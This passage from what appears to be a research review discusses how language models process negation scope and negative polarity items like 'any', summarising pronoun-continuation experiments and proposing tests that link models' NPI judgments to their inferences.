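*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests the scope of negation through its effect on a later pronoun. After "The farmer owned a cow", a speaker can continue "It was away on the meadow". After "The farmer didn't own a cow", this continuation makes no sense, because there is no cow for "it" to refer to. "A cow" is in the same position as the NPI phrase "any cows" in "The farmer didn't own any cows", so the test concerns the same scope without requiring a particular word.

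Experimenters have to avoid some exceptions. *Intensional Anaphora* (2026) discusses "Jerry doesn't own a car—they are too much of a hassle!", where "they" refers to cars in general. The singular "it" doesn't allow this reading.

Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of the same continuation after different first sentences, in four Llama models and two older OpenAI models. For comparison, they asked people to choose the more acceptable version and kept the answers of the 85 participants who passed an attention check. All six models gave the continuation a higher probability when the cow existed in the first sentence, and people also chose that version.

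Double negation was harder. If it was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow, then he did own one, and "it" can refer to the cow again. People reliably chose this version over the single negation, though less often than they chose the plain affirmative sentence. Three of the models had trouble, and both 8-billion-parameter Llama models preferred the single negation.

A model could correctly accept "any" in a sentence and still misunderstand the negation. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own any cows" is acceptable because "didn't" licenses "any" in its own clause, but the two negations cancel, so it means that the farmer owned at least one cow. A model that registered only the nearest negation would accept the sentence but wrongly conclude that the farmer owned none.

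The models' results also changed easily with wording. When the continuation began with "In fact", most of them did better on double negation, but all six now gave the continuation a higher probability when the cow did not exist than when it did. People's choices hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on particular words. The scoring may exaggerate this reliance because it includes the probability of "In fact" itself, which is an odd way to continue after a plain statement that the farmer owned a cow. Scoring only the words from "it" onward would remove that problem.

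A similar effect appeared with "or". "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" is acceptable because the second half is about the case where the manuscript exists. "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden by the librarian" is contradictory. Models distinguished the acceptable version from the contradictory one almost perfectly when the acceptable version contained "either", but were close to chance when it did not.

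### Testing form and meaning in the same model

High scores on both kinds of test would not show that a model uses the meaning of negation to choose "any". In people, the evidence for a connection is that a person's own inferences predict their NPI ratings better than other people's inferences do. Jumelet and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to look for a similar connection in models, but a search found no study comparing a model's entailment judgments with its NPI judgments.

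The experiment with people could be adapted as follows:

1. Choose environments on which models are likely to differ, such as "only", "most" and "exactly 12".
2. Measure how acceptable each model finds "any" in each environment.
3. Measure whether the model accepts inferences there from general to specific terms, for instance from "Exactly 12 aliens saw birds" to "Exactly 12 aliens saw doves", and also the reverse.
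4. Test whether a model's own inferences predict its NPI judgments better than another model's inferences do.

Plain "not" would be a poor choice for comparing models, since nearly every recent model accepts "any" after it. The comparison is necessary because models learn from similar text, so their average judgments could agree even if using "any" correctly and understanding negation were unrelated abilities.

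Both judgments should also come from the same kind of measurement. Tang found clearer support for "any" after "only" by asking models directly than by measuring probabilities. An experimenter who took NPI judgments from probabilities and inferences from direct questions might miss a connection between the two.

The inferences to test may depend on the language. For English "any", the relevant inferences go from general to specific terms. The Mandarin words that Tang studied seem to depend on nonveridicality, so a better test for them is to ask whether "Perhaps Zhang Wei bought fruit" implies that he did.

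Even a strong correlation would not show whether the same representation produces both judgments. Researchers could test this by copying the polarity of "John did not visit" into "John visited" in Qwen3-8B, then checking both the model's conclusions and the probability of "any" as the next word. They could also remove the direction that Tang found for licensing "any" and check whether the model starts making mistakes about what follows from "not". If only one ability got worse, the two would probably rely on different information.

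Such a test would need several sets of sentences. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) switched off a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small that strongly affected its response to negation. By their measure, this weakened the response on sentences they had built from templates but slightly strengthened it on an outside set of 360 pairs. Each licensor would also need its own test. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found differences in how a model processes "no", "if" and superlatives, so its use of "any" might depend on meaning after some licensors and on familiar word pairs after others.
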